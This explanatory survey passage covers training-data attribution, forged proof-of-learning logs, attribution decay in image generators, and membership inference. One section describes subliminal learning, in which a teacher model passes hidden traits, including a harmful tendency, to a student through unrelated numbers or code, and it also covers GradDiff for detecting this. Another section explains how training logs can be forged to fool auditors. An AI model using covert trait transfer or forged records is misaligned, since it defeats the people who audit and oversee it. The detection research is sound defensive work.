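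*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that training with a fixed seed repeated exactly only when the software ran in deterministic mode, which added no overhead at that scale. But training in deterministic mode diverged from training in the default mode almost immediately, so a developer can't switch it on later to recreate an ordinary run. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), even deterministic settings generally guarantee identical results only on the same type of hardware and the same software version.

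A developer could also save gradients. Training code computes what each example contributes to an update and then discards it, and most attribution tools later go through the whole data set again to recompute it. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) instead saves a compressed copy during training. For each layer, it takes the inputs and the output gradients, the same two lists that Kronecker-factored curvature uses. It shrinks each list to eight numbers by random projection, then multiplies each number in one list by each number in the other, which leaves 64 numbers per layer. It estimates the curvature from the same short lists.

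For the 34 layers Nautiyal tracked in a billion-weight model, this comes to about 2,200 numbers per example. At two bytes per number, storing them for all 146 million sequences of a Pythia run would take about 640 gigabytes. Nautiyal tested the method only on LoRA fine-tuning, so how well it would work on a full run is unknown.

Traceprop added 2.6% to the training time of the billion-weight model and 11.3% to that of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The best configuration of LogIX, an existing tool, added 10.7% and 27.0%. The two had nearly the same LDS on a small transformer, 0.641 for Traceprop and 0.639 for LogIX, so Traceprop's advantage is speed.

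There is only weak evidence that the saved gradients are useful for larger models. When Nautiyal fine-tuned a Pythia model with 160 million weights to classify sentiment, the highest LDS was about 0.07, too low to tell the methods apart. Nautiyal argues that this is because a pretrained model depends very little on any one fine-tuning example. In a search for mislabelled examples, the attribution scores did no better than ranking examples by gradient size.

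### Models built for tracing

Developers can also design a model so that influence is easier to trace. One way is to train separate models on separate parts of the data, which makes exact removal much cheaper. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, keep a single model but change its last stage. A transformer normally converts its final internal list of numbers, the hidden state, directly into a score for every possible next token. Their design, PRISM, first compares the hidden state $z$ with thousands of learned patterns called prototypes. It keeps the most similar ones, such as 32 out of 16,384, and writes the hidden state as

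$$z = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} a_i p_i + r$$

where $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ measures how similar it is to the hidden state, and $r$ is whatever the prototypes fail to explain. Each active prototype then has a definite share in every token's score. Extra penalties during training pull the prototypes towards the hidden states of real training text, so each one represents a group of similar passages.

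Tracing an answer requires only a short record for each position in the training text, mainly of which prototypes were active and how strongly. With these records, scoring was 470 times faster than EK-FAC on a model with 124 million weights. At 1.6 billion weights, the prototypes added 1.7% to the size of the model and slowed training by 2.7%. After training on 10 billion tokens, average accuracy on seven benchmarks matched an ordinary model's with one training set (about 49%) and was 2.4 points lower with another.

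Ley and colleagues checked their rankings against those of EK-FAC and found substantial overlap, but EK-FAC is itself an approximation. PRISM's scores also cover only influence that passes through the prototypes. If a document mainly changed the layers that compute the hidden state, the scores would miss most of its effect.

### Forging a training log

A developer accused of training on a stolen book might produce a log that doesn't mention it. The usual way to check such a log comes from proof-of-learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues devised so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves. The log contains checkpoints, the batch used at each step, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next step with the logged batch, and accepts the step if the result is close enough to the next checkpoint:

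$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \text{step}(\theta_t, \text{batch}_t) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ allows for rounding differences. Jia and colleagues expected that a thief who had stolen only the finished weights would have to invent an entire run, and that this would be about as hard as training. But in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out that a dishonest developer already has the real log and only needs to change the steps that used the book.

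They call this forging. In the earlier example with three weights, the batch of A and B had the same total gradient as D alone. A developer who had trained on D could write "A and B" in the log, and the step would pass the check.

Large batches make forging easier because their average gradients are all similar. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all the weights, $b$ the batch size, $\bar{g}$ the batch's average gradient and $\mu$ the average over the whole source of data. Then

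$$P\left(\lVert \bar{g} - \mu \rVert \ge r\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b r^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 and the batch has 10,000 examples, at most 1% of batches are 0.1 or more from $\mu$, so two random batches are within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time. Thudi and colleagues used this reasoning to prove that forged data sets exist for any threshold above zero, if the developer can choose the batch size and collect unlimited new data.

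They also tried it on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They picked training steps that had used a certain image, drew random batches without that image, and kept the batch whose update was closest to the real one. With 1,000 images per batch, the distance between the real and forged weights after a step was around $10^{-6}$. They conclude that neither the weights nor a log of this kind can prove that a model never used a document. They think a developer can prove only that it ran a particular training procedure, and that an outsider must be able to audit that procedure.

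### How hard is forging in practice?

An error of $10^{-6}$ should be judged against the error from repeating an honest step. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the errors from forged and honest steps for four small models. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the honest error was never more than about $10^{-6}$, and for a digit classifier it was around $10^{-8}$. When they forged whole batches, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest error. A verifier who had measured the honest error would easily catch these forgeries.

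Replacing one example and leaving the rest of the batch alone was easier. The error ranged from close to the honest level to nearly 100,000 times larger. Forging worked best when the model already predicted the example well, because the example's gradient was then small and easy to replace. But a forger has to succeed at every step that used the example, including early ones when its gradient was large.

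These results are less reassuring for language models. The gap between forged and honest errors was smallest with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that speeds up training on modern GPUs, and when only one example in 100 had to be replaced. Someone forging a language model's log might need to replace only one document in a batch of thousands. The largest model that Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million weights, so their experiments don't show how large the gap would be for a language model.

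Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, argue that a verifier should accept no error. That is possible with deterministic software on the original hardware. But when Suliman and colleagues repeated deterministic steps on a different type of GPU, the error in an honest rerun rose from zero to $10^{-6}$. A threshold of $10^{-8}$ would therefore reject an honest developer whose hardware differed from the verifier's, while a threshold of $10^{-6}$ would allow about as much error as Thudi and colleagues reported for their forged batches.

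A forger could avoid the threshold problem by finding a different batch with exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues studied this for simple, fully connected networks that classify images. With one image per batch it is impossible, because no two labelled images have the same gradient. With larger batches it becomes a matter of counting equations. If there are $b$ images with $d$ pixels each, and the first layer of the network has $d_1$ units, infinitely many altered batches have the same gradient whenever

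$$db > d_1(d + b)$$

The left side is the number of pixel values the forger can adjust, and the right side is the number of equations they must satisfy. For 32 images of 784 pixels and a layer of 8 units, that is 25,088 adjustable values and 6,528 equations. The condition can hold only if the layer has fewer units than the batch has images, but forging may still be possible when the condition fails. Even when solutions exist, most contain pixel values that no real image could have. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient method for finding valid solutions and suspect that no such method exists.

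Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how much of the space of possible data a forger could use. They consider all the data points whose gradient is within $\varepsilon$ of the one the forger wants to imitate. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of this set shrinks at least in proportion to $\varepsilon$. For a broader class of models it shrinks at least as fast as

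$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ is the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the gradient. If $d - r$ is 20 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, this is $10^{-20}$, ignoring constants. Someone picking points at random would almost never find a usable one. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would have to construct unusual data, which a verifier might detect with statistical tests.

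This result and Thudi and colleagues' proof appear to conflict because they describe different situations. Thudi and colleagues keep the threshold fixed and let the batches grow, while Dixit and colleagues keep the batch size fixed and tighten the threshold. A strict verifier is closer to Dixit and colleagues' case. But they measure volumes in a continuous space, and text consists of separate tokens, so their result does not apply directly to language models.

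Even if few replacements would work, a forger who already has one can use it. If the training data contained two copies of an article, the forger can swap one for the other in the log, and the step will pass even with a threshold of zero. A close paraphrase might pass a looser check. Web data contains many near-duplicates, so a developer told to remove one copy of a text could often name another in its place.

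Checking a complete log also takes about as much computation as the original training, so a verifier would probably test only a sample of steps. If a document appeared in only one of 143,000 steps and the record of that step was forged, a random 1% sample would have a 1% chance of including it.

Making the log harder to change afterwards would help. Abdullah X's system hashes the planned data order, producing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the plan. A developer who published the hash before training couldn't rewrite the plan after receiving a complaint. They could still train on data that wasn't in the plan, so a verifier would also have to recompute some of the training steps.

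## Does any single source still matter in a very large training set?

Good records make a leave-one-out test possible, but the test may show that no single source made a difference. Dai and Gifford (2026) report in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* that once an image generator's training set is large enough, removing any one image, or even everything by one artist, tends to leave a given generated picture almost unchanged. They call this trend "attribution decay."

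The experiments use diffusion models, the kind of AI behind most image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting with pure random noise and removing a little at a time. If two models start from the same noise, any difference between their pictures must come from the models.

### Removing a source without retraining

The usual leave-one-out test requires one extra training run per source. Dai and Gifford avoid this by building each generator as an ensemble of separate diffusion models. Each member trains on a different but overlapping part of the data, and the generator averages the members' outputs at every step. To remove a source, they switch off every member that trained on it.

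This works only if switching off those members doesn't remove other sources too. With four members and six sources, the solution is to give each source a different pair of members:

| Source | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To remove A, we switch off members 1 and 2. Members 3 and 4 were not trained on A. Member 3 was trained on B, D and F, and member 4 on C, E and F, so all five other sources are still represented.

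The same thing happens whichever source we remove, because every row has the same number of 1s. Removing A could wipe out another source only if all of that source's members were also A's members. Each source has exactly two members and no two sources have the same pair, so removing A wipes out no other source.

With $n$ members, the number of sources this scheme can handle is

$$\binom{n}{n/2}$$

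which is 6 for four members and 705,432 for 22. Most of the ensembles in Dai and Gifford's preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, had 22 members. For a set of 50,000 images, 22 training runs therefore did the work of 50,000.

The removal is exact in that the remaining members contain no trace of A. But it isn't the same as retraining the ensemble without A, because it also discards half of the ensemble. F also has more influence, since it now appears in every remaining member. These side effects probably make the picture change more than retraining would, so they are unlikely to explain why pictures from large training sets change so little. They could exaggerate the trend, though. Members trained on small samples probably differ more from each other, so dropping half of them would change the picture more when the training set is small.

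### How the effect shrinks

Dai and Gifford measure how far a picture can move when one source disappears. If $y$ is the original picture, $y_{-i}$ is the picture made from the same noise without source $i$, and $d$ is a measure of the difference between two pictures, then the counterfactual radius is

$$\text{CR}(y) = \max_i \, d(y, y_{-i})$$

A large radius means that at least one source mattered a lot, while a small one means that no source did when removed alone. Differences were measured pixel by pixel and with OpenCLIP, a model that compares what pictures show.

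They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images of handwritten digits, clothes, faces, artworks and other subjects. The average radius fell roughly as a power of the number of images $N$:

$$\text{average CR} \approx C N^{-a}$$

Under this rule, every tenfold increase in the training set divides the radius by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the size of the training set accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles in the pixel-based radius and 59% in the OpenCLIP version. The radius falls even though it is a maximum, and a larger set has more sources to try removing and so more chances for one of them to make a big difference.

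The trend also held when a source was larger than a single image. In six of the ensembles, each source was all the photographs of one person, and in two it was all the works by one artist.

Several other things might have caused the decline, and Dai and Gifford tested the most obvious ones:

| Possible problem | Test |
|---|---|
| Switching off members isn't the same as retraining | Train 1,282 models from scratch, covering every leave-one-out case for sets of 256 and 1,024 digits |
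| One source is a smaller share of a larger set | Divide the digits into 96 groups, so that each removal takes out about 1% whatever the size of the set |
| Models see each image more often when the set is small | Use the same number of passes through sets of 10,627 and 162,770 faces |
| Users normally control generators with text | Train face generators that take text prompts, on 712 to 162,770 images |

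The radius fell in every case. The retraining test matters most because it avoids the side effects of switching off half an ensemble. But it covers only a fourfold increase in the number of small grey digits, so the evidence for a decline at larger sizes still comes from ensembles.

The fixed-group test makes it unlikely that the decline comes only from shrinking shares, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the 1% that mattered most to a picture. Dai and Gifford grouped the digits at random, and one random 1% of a set of digits looks much like any other. Serrà and colleagues found that removing images at random hardly changed a generator's pictures, while removing the same number of well-chosen images changed them more.

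A radius of exactly zero, where removing any single source leaves the output unchanged, is rare. Dai and Gifford tested for this with an ensemble that drew digits in pure black and white, so that two pictures could match exactly. They sorted nearly 60,000 training digits into 190 sources of about 316 each. For 14 of 3,731 generated digits, the picture stayed the same whichever source was removed. Each of the others changed at least slightly when some source was removed, so "unattributable" usually means that the change was small.

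### When the closest match isn't the cause

Attribution decay also makes the common practice of tracing a picture to the training image it most resembles less reliable. In one of Dai and Gifford's examples, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the ensemble produced a clearly different picture. In another example, an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture closest to *View of Castel Gandolfo* by Thomas Jones, and removing everything by Jones barely changed it.

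To estimate how often such matches are wrong, they removed the source of the closest match, generated the picture again and checked whether the same source still came out closest. If it did, they reasoned, the source couldn't have been responsible. Matches can also change for unrelated reasons, so they corrected for this by removing other sources at random:

$$\text{false attribution rate} \approx \frac{P(\text{match unchanged after removing the matched source})}{P(\text{match unchanged after removing another source})}$$

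For example, if the match survives 72% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, the estimated rate is 0.8. The rate rose as the training sets grew, and did so almost without interruption in two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and one on clothes.

All of this evidence comes from diffusion models, and the largest training set had 162,770 images, whereas some commercial generators train on about a billion. According to the preprint's extrapolation, the changes would be hard to see with 100 million images. But the trend is an average, and Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which a commercial-scale generator still produced near-copies of training images about once in a million attempts. Nobody has established whether the same decline occurs in large language models.

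Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy causes attribution decay. If many images teach the model the same feature, it can still learn that feature when any one of them is removed. If this conjecture is right, language models should show attribution decay too, since redundancy comes from the data rather than the type of model. Removing near-duplicates from a training set, which developers usually do to reduce copying, might also make the remaining sources easier to trace.

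### Does no effect mean no responsibility?

Dai argues in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that a piece of data "didn't affect the output" if removing it leaves the output unchanged. If this is true of every piece when removed on its own, it doesn't make much sense to attribute the output to any of them.

Removing any one source may change nothing even when removing all of them together would, because each single removal leaves the others in place. Suppose a woman makes a sweet tomato sauce from a recipe that appears in two of her cookbooks. She would still have made the sauce without either one, but not without both. Leave-one-out removes one source at a time, so it gives each book an influence of zero, even though the recipe came from the books.

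Game theory has a standard way of sharing credit in such cases, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. We add the sources one at a time and credit each with the change it makes on arrival. A source's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ B(\text{earlier sources and } i) - B(\text{earlier sources}) \big]$$

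Here $n$ is the number of sources and $B$ is the behaviour, which is 1 if the sauce is sweet and 0 if it isn't. Two cookbooks can be added in two orders. In each order, the first book supplies the recipe and gets a credit of 1, and the second gets 0. Each book comes first once, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

| Situation | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either book is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
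| She needs both books | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Only the first book has the recipe | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between having all the sources and having none. Leave-one-out scores may not: they add up to 0 in the first row and 2 in the second.

The Shapley value is the same in the first two rows, even though stopping her from making the sauce would mean removing both books in the first case and only one in the second. It also rewards duplication. If one of the two authors republishes the recipe under another title, that author has two of the three books and gets two thirds of the credit. Calculating the value exactly also requires a separate training run for every possible subset of sources, which is about a million runs for twenty sources.

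If a thousand sources are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of one thousandth of the total. This supports Dai and Gifford's finding that a single source matters very little in a large, redundant set, but not the further claim that the sources together had no effect on the output.

Redundancy can also hide much larger removals. As a toy example, suppose that 1,000 web pages state a fact, and that each has an independent 1% chance of teaching it to a model. With $m$ pages, the chance that the model learns the fact is $1 - 0.99^m$:

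| Pages removed | Chance that the model learns the fact |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.996% |
| 1 | 99.996% |
| 500 | 99.3% |
| 900 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0% |

Removing one page lowers the chance by less than one in two million. The effects of all 1,000 single removals add up to about 0.04 percentage points, but removing all the pages together lowers the chance by nearly 100 percentage points. A method that scores each page separately and adds up the scores would therefore miss almost all of the effect.

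Dai and Gifford acknowledge that their results concern single sources and don't rule out attribution to larger groups. They add that researchers usually test attribution methods by removing many examples at once, which explains how those methods can pass their tests while leave-one-out finds so little. The remaining disagreement is about what to conclude from a small radius, which matters most in copyright.

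### What critics and lawyers made of it

A copyright owner who accuses someone of copying usually has to show that the accused had access to the work. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access" if a company collects enough data for attribution to decay. They cite a guide to clean-room evidence, which shows that similarities can arise without copying by having engineers build a product without ever seeing a rival's. A model trained without an artist's work could provide similar evidence. That experiment is evidence about whether the work made a difference, but the company still had access to the work, since it trained its actual model on it.

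Dai seems aware of how odd the argument is. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai says that if training counts as infringement, then "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Yavuz, a visual artist, doubts that anyone will be persuaded that theft is acceptable on a large enough scale.

Some of the coverage also blurred the difference between removing a file and removing a work. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests that a generator could lose all of Picasso's work and still produce something like a Picasso. Yavuz asked Dai about a similar case involving David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Dai called the case speculative but said that a generator might still produce something like the painting if the data contained traces of it.

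Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing for more than 20 years, says in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* that this is why the claim is weaker than it sounds. If an output is recognizably a particular painting, the information came from the training data. Removing one file leaves the reproductions, crops and descriptions of the painting that a large data set also contains. A fairer test for Hockney would remove everything that depicts or imitates the painting.

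Melcher also concludes that a trained model no longer contains the information about which training images produced an output, so no future tool could recover it. The experiments don't establish this. In Homer and colleagues' DNA mixtures, a person who supplied a thousandth of the DNA barely changed the frequency of any single genetic variant, but tens of thousands of these tiny shifts together revealed that the person's DNA was present. A training image might likewise have a negligible effect on each generated picture and still be detectable from many pictures together, or from the model's weights.

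James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that working attribution would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. Since the paper gives reason to think that attribution will fail for the models people care about, Grimmelmann expects courts and technologists to need other ways of assessing copying. (Whether the weights themselves count as a copy is a separate issue, on which Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to ask how easily someone can extract the work.)

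Gifford suggests that a company could use the method to keep generating pictures until one had a small enough radius, and offer only that one. Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt such methods if they want to claim that their outputs aren't derived from individual works. Melcher objects that this presents a model nobody can trace as a compliance achievement. The redundancy example supports part of that objection, because a picture could pass the radius test and still depend entirely on a hundred copies of one photograph if the company counted each copy as a separate source.

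### Influence that shows only in groups

If single removals show nothing, an investigator can remove larger groups. Retraining a generator without each group is expensive, so *GUDA* (2026) uses unlearning, which is a short period of further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The method makes one unlearned copy of the generator for each group, such as a style of art. It then compares how well the original and each copy account for a picture $x$:

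$$\text{score}_k(x) = \text{ELBO}(x; \theta) - \text{ELBO}(x; \theta_{-k})$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights and $\theta_{-k}$ is the weights after unlearning group $k$. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) stands in for the log-probability that a model gives a picture, which is hard to calculate directly for a diffusion model. A high score means the picture became much less likely after the generator unlearned the group.

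The unlearning happens once, in advance, so tracing a new picture requires no further training. With 20 styles, for instance, it would take 21 evaluations. In tests on object categories and artistic styles, *GUDA* found the most influential groups more reliably than methods based on visual similarity or on tracing individual images.

An unlearned copy only approximates a model retrained without the group. Groups can also be redundant with each other. If two of them are closely related styles, each may make up for the loss of the other, and both could score low. Very large groups avoid this problem but make the attribution less informative. Dai and Gifford remark that treating the whole training set as one source would make every attribution correct, but their results suggest that a useful group has to be larger than one person or one artist.

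For language models, a group can be a region of the training text, such as one type of writing on one subject. Testing a few hundred regions would be far easier than testing billions of documents. But if we divided the 5.9 trillion tokens from Olmo 3's first stage of training into 500 equal regions, each would contain about 12 billion. If we linked an ability to one of them, we would learn something about what kind of text teaches it but almost nothing about whose text it was.

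The sources that matter sometimes don't form an obvious group. In Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar tests, sentences such as "The boy hurt his knee" seemed to help models with reflexive pronouns, even though they contain none. An investigator who defines the group as sentences with *himself* or *herself* leaves out this indirect evidence, but including every sentence that links a noun with a gender may take in a large part of the corpus.

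### Traits that no single document displays

A reader who knows what to look for can at least see indirect evidence about grammar. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, a model picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers generated by another model, though none of the lists had anything to do with owls. Anthropic's account of the work describes the same effect when the data was computer code or step-by-step reasoning about maths problems, and when the trait was a harmful tendency rather than a favourite animal.

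The 2025 preprint, *Subliminal learning*, includes a theorem that helps explain this. If a student and a teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the subject. We can see why by assuming that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change $\Delta_T$, and that training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let $J$ be the table of rates at which the outputs on the training inputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, and the student's first step is

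$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The teacher and student copies both start at (0, 0), and the teacher then moves to (0.2, 0.1). The input (1, 0) stands for a question about owls, and (1, 1) stands for a request for numbers. The teacher outputs 0.2 for the owl question and 0.3 for the number request. One training step on the teacher's answer to the number request, with a step size of 0.1, moves the student's weights to (0.03, 0.03). The student's answer to the owl question rises from 0 to 0.03, although the student was not trained on that question.

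The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will carry over. If the number request had been (−1, 3), the student's weights would have moved to (−0.01, 0.03), which is closer to the teacher overall, but the student's answer to the owl question would have gone down. The theorem also covers only one small step from a shared starting point.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* later examined two open language models and found that instructing the teacher to love owls had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal state. The student learned a similar vector during training. Each document would then need to push the student only slightly in the same direction.

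The effect may come from a small part of the text. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues trace it to "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different next tokens. These made up about 5% to 18% of tokens and were usually enough to pass on the preference. The effect was fragile, and mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed it.

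Identifying such a trait is hard when the investigator doesn't know what it is. In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda introduced a method for this, GradDiff, in *GhostBusters*. They used a published test set in which one teacher had a hidden preference and another didn't. GradDiff compares the two teachers' data sets as a whole, through the gradients they produce, instead of looking for suspicious documents.

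Comparing whole data sets can work because adding up many contributions makes what they have in common easier to detect, even though it usually hides where they came from. Suppose the trait shifts some feature of each response's gradient by a twentieth of the normal variation between pairs of responses. That shift is too small to detect in one pair. Averaging over 4,000 pairs shrinks the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{4000}$, or about 63, so the shift is then roughly three times as large as the remaining noise.

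Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the research, lists the hidden preferences as Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the UK. Each data set had 4,000 responses with clean counterparts. GradDiff wasn't given the preferences, and the themes it found were US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. These are close enough to show an investigator where to look, though British spelling is only a clue to the preference for the UK.

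The influence may also have been uneven. According to the same summary, a second method, which used knowledge of the trait, chose 1% of the responses and replaced them with their clean counterparts. This cut the rate at which the student mentioned the favoured subject from 63% to 31%, while replacing a random 1% cut it only to 61%. If these figures are right, about 40 of the 4,000 responses accounted for half of the effect, even though the trait wasn't obvious in them.

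Rosser and colleagues describe their test set as unrealistically favourable. The methods also took a lot of computation, even on a model with 12 billion weights. GradDiff needed a clean set for comparison, so an investigator with only the suspect responses would first need comparable ones from a teacher without the trait.

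## Can it be shown that a particular document was used?

A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book wants to know whether the book was in the training data, and may not need to know how much it mattered. Researchers use the term membership inference for tests of whether a document was in the training data, and they call the documents that were in it members. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that such tests could work on classifiers trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of the paper's data sets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

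### Comparing losses

Training lowers a model's loss on the text it uses, so the simplest test calls a document a member if its loss is below some threshold. But some text is easy for any model to predict. A page of clichés may have a low loss in a model that never trained on it, and a page of chemical formulas may have a high loss in a model that did. A common correction, which *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes, compares the suspect model with a reference model:

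$$\text{score}(x) = \ell_{\text{ref}}(x) - \ell(x)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are the losses on document $x$ in the suspect model and the reference model. A document with a loss of 3.0 in the suspect model and 3.3 in the reference model is then more suspicious than one with a loss of 1.0 in both.

One reference model can't show how much the loss varies between training runs. The likelihood-ratio test therefore uses many. The tester trains each reference model on a random half of a large pool of documents, so that about half the models include any given document and half don't. This gives two distributions of losses for the document, and the test asks which of them the suspect model's loss fits better:

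$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell(x) \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\ell(x) \mid \text{trained without } x)}$$

Suppose a document's loss averages 2.90 in models trained with it and 3.00 in models trained without it, and follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. A loss of 2.88 in the suspect model is then about 16 times as likely if the model was trained on the document as if it wasn't.

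The usual summary of a test's accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. But the AUC can mislead if the aim is to accuse someone. A test that identifies 5% of members with certainty and guesses about everything else has an AUC of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely better than guessing, even though its certain verdicts are all correct. Suppose another test flags 60% of members and 10% of non-members. If 100 of 10,000 candidate documents were in the data, it would flag 60 documents correctly and 990 wrongly. Researchers therefore also report the share of members a test flags when its false-positive rate, the share of non-members it flags, is very low, such as 1%.

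### Benchmarks that gave the answer away

Several early tests for language models had AUCs of around 0.8, but much of that success came from how researchers had chosen the documents. A benchmark called WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. An article about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023 can't have been in data collected in 2022, which anyone can tell without consulting the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check by Das and colleagues, who trained a classifier that only counted words and had no access to a language model. It caught 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best membership test.

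The same flaw appears in audio. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026), a membership test had an AUC of 0.938 on a standard speech collection, but acoustic features reached 0.998 without the model.

Splitting one collection at random should avoid the problem, but removing every non-member that overlaps with the training data can bring it back, because the remaining non-members are no longer typical of the collection. On some splits made this way, word counts alone separated members from non-members with an AUC of up to 0.86.

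Wang and colleagues found a cleaner comparison in the Pythia models, whose developers published the shuffled order of the training data. For the checkpoint at step 97,000, they used text from before that step as members and later text as non-members. Word counting then did no better than chance at telling the two apart. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead matched members and non-members by vocabulary, and by date and quality where possible. Undoing the matching raised the AUC of the plain loss test on mathematical web pages by 0.29 but lowered that of another test by 0.31 on the same pages, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score cannot correct a flawed benchmark.

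### How well the tests work

By 2024, researchers who controlled for these differences were finding that the common tests barely beat guessing on language models. It wasn't clear whether the tests were too weak or the models revealed too little. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the likelihood-ratio test at a larger scale than anyone had before, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each attack. Shi and colleagues ran 18 tests that needed less compute on Olmo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduces a test, EZ-MIA, and applies it to fine-tuning data.

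| Test | Models | Data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six common tests (Wang and colleagues) | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion weights | First stage of training | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Likelihood ratio (Hayes and colleagues) | 10 million to 1 billion weights | First stage, one pass | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| Best of 18 tests (Shi and colleagues) | Olmo 2, 1 to 32 billion weights | All stages | 0.68 |
| Average of the better tests (Shi and colleagues) | Olmo 2, 1 to 32 billion weights | Curated maths problems | 0.86 |
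| EZ-MIA | GPT-2, full fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| EZ-MIA | GPT-J and Llama 2, 6 to 7 billion weights, LoRA | Fine-tuning | 0.86 |

Hayes and colleagues found that the signal exists but is unreliable for a single document. Half of their candidates were members. Of the 1,000 that the test rated most likely to be members of one model's data, 713 were. For many documents, changing the order of the training data could change the test's result. Repetition made documents easier to detect. The test had an AUC of 0.74 on a model that made two passes over half the data, compared with 0.62 on a model that made one pass over all of it. Documents from late in training were also easier to detect.

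Training documents weren't consistently easier to detect in bigger models. In Hayes and colleagues' tests, which increased the training data in proportion to model size, the AUC was 0.70 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.55 for one with a billion. Shi and colleagues saw improvement up to 13 billion weights and almost none from there to 32 billion. Their best test, Zlib, is one of the oldest. It compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after file compression, which roughly adjusts for text that is easy to predict.

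The curated maths problems are an exception that repetition doesn't explain. One set appeared only about 1.5 times in the training data but was easier to detect than web pages that appeared nine times. Mathematical web pages and forum posts were about as hard to detect as other text. A novelist's book probably has more in common with the web pages than with exam-style questions, though popular books are a special case, discussed below.

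### Why a low loss isn't proof

To persuade a judge, the novelist needs more than a suspicious score. She has to show that the score would be unlikely if the developer hadn't used her book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that she can't do this by measuring the loss on ordinary text, however good the test becomes. The number she needs is

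$$\text{FPR} = P(\text{test accuses} \mid \text{model trained on } D \text{ without } x)$$

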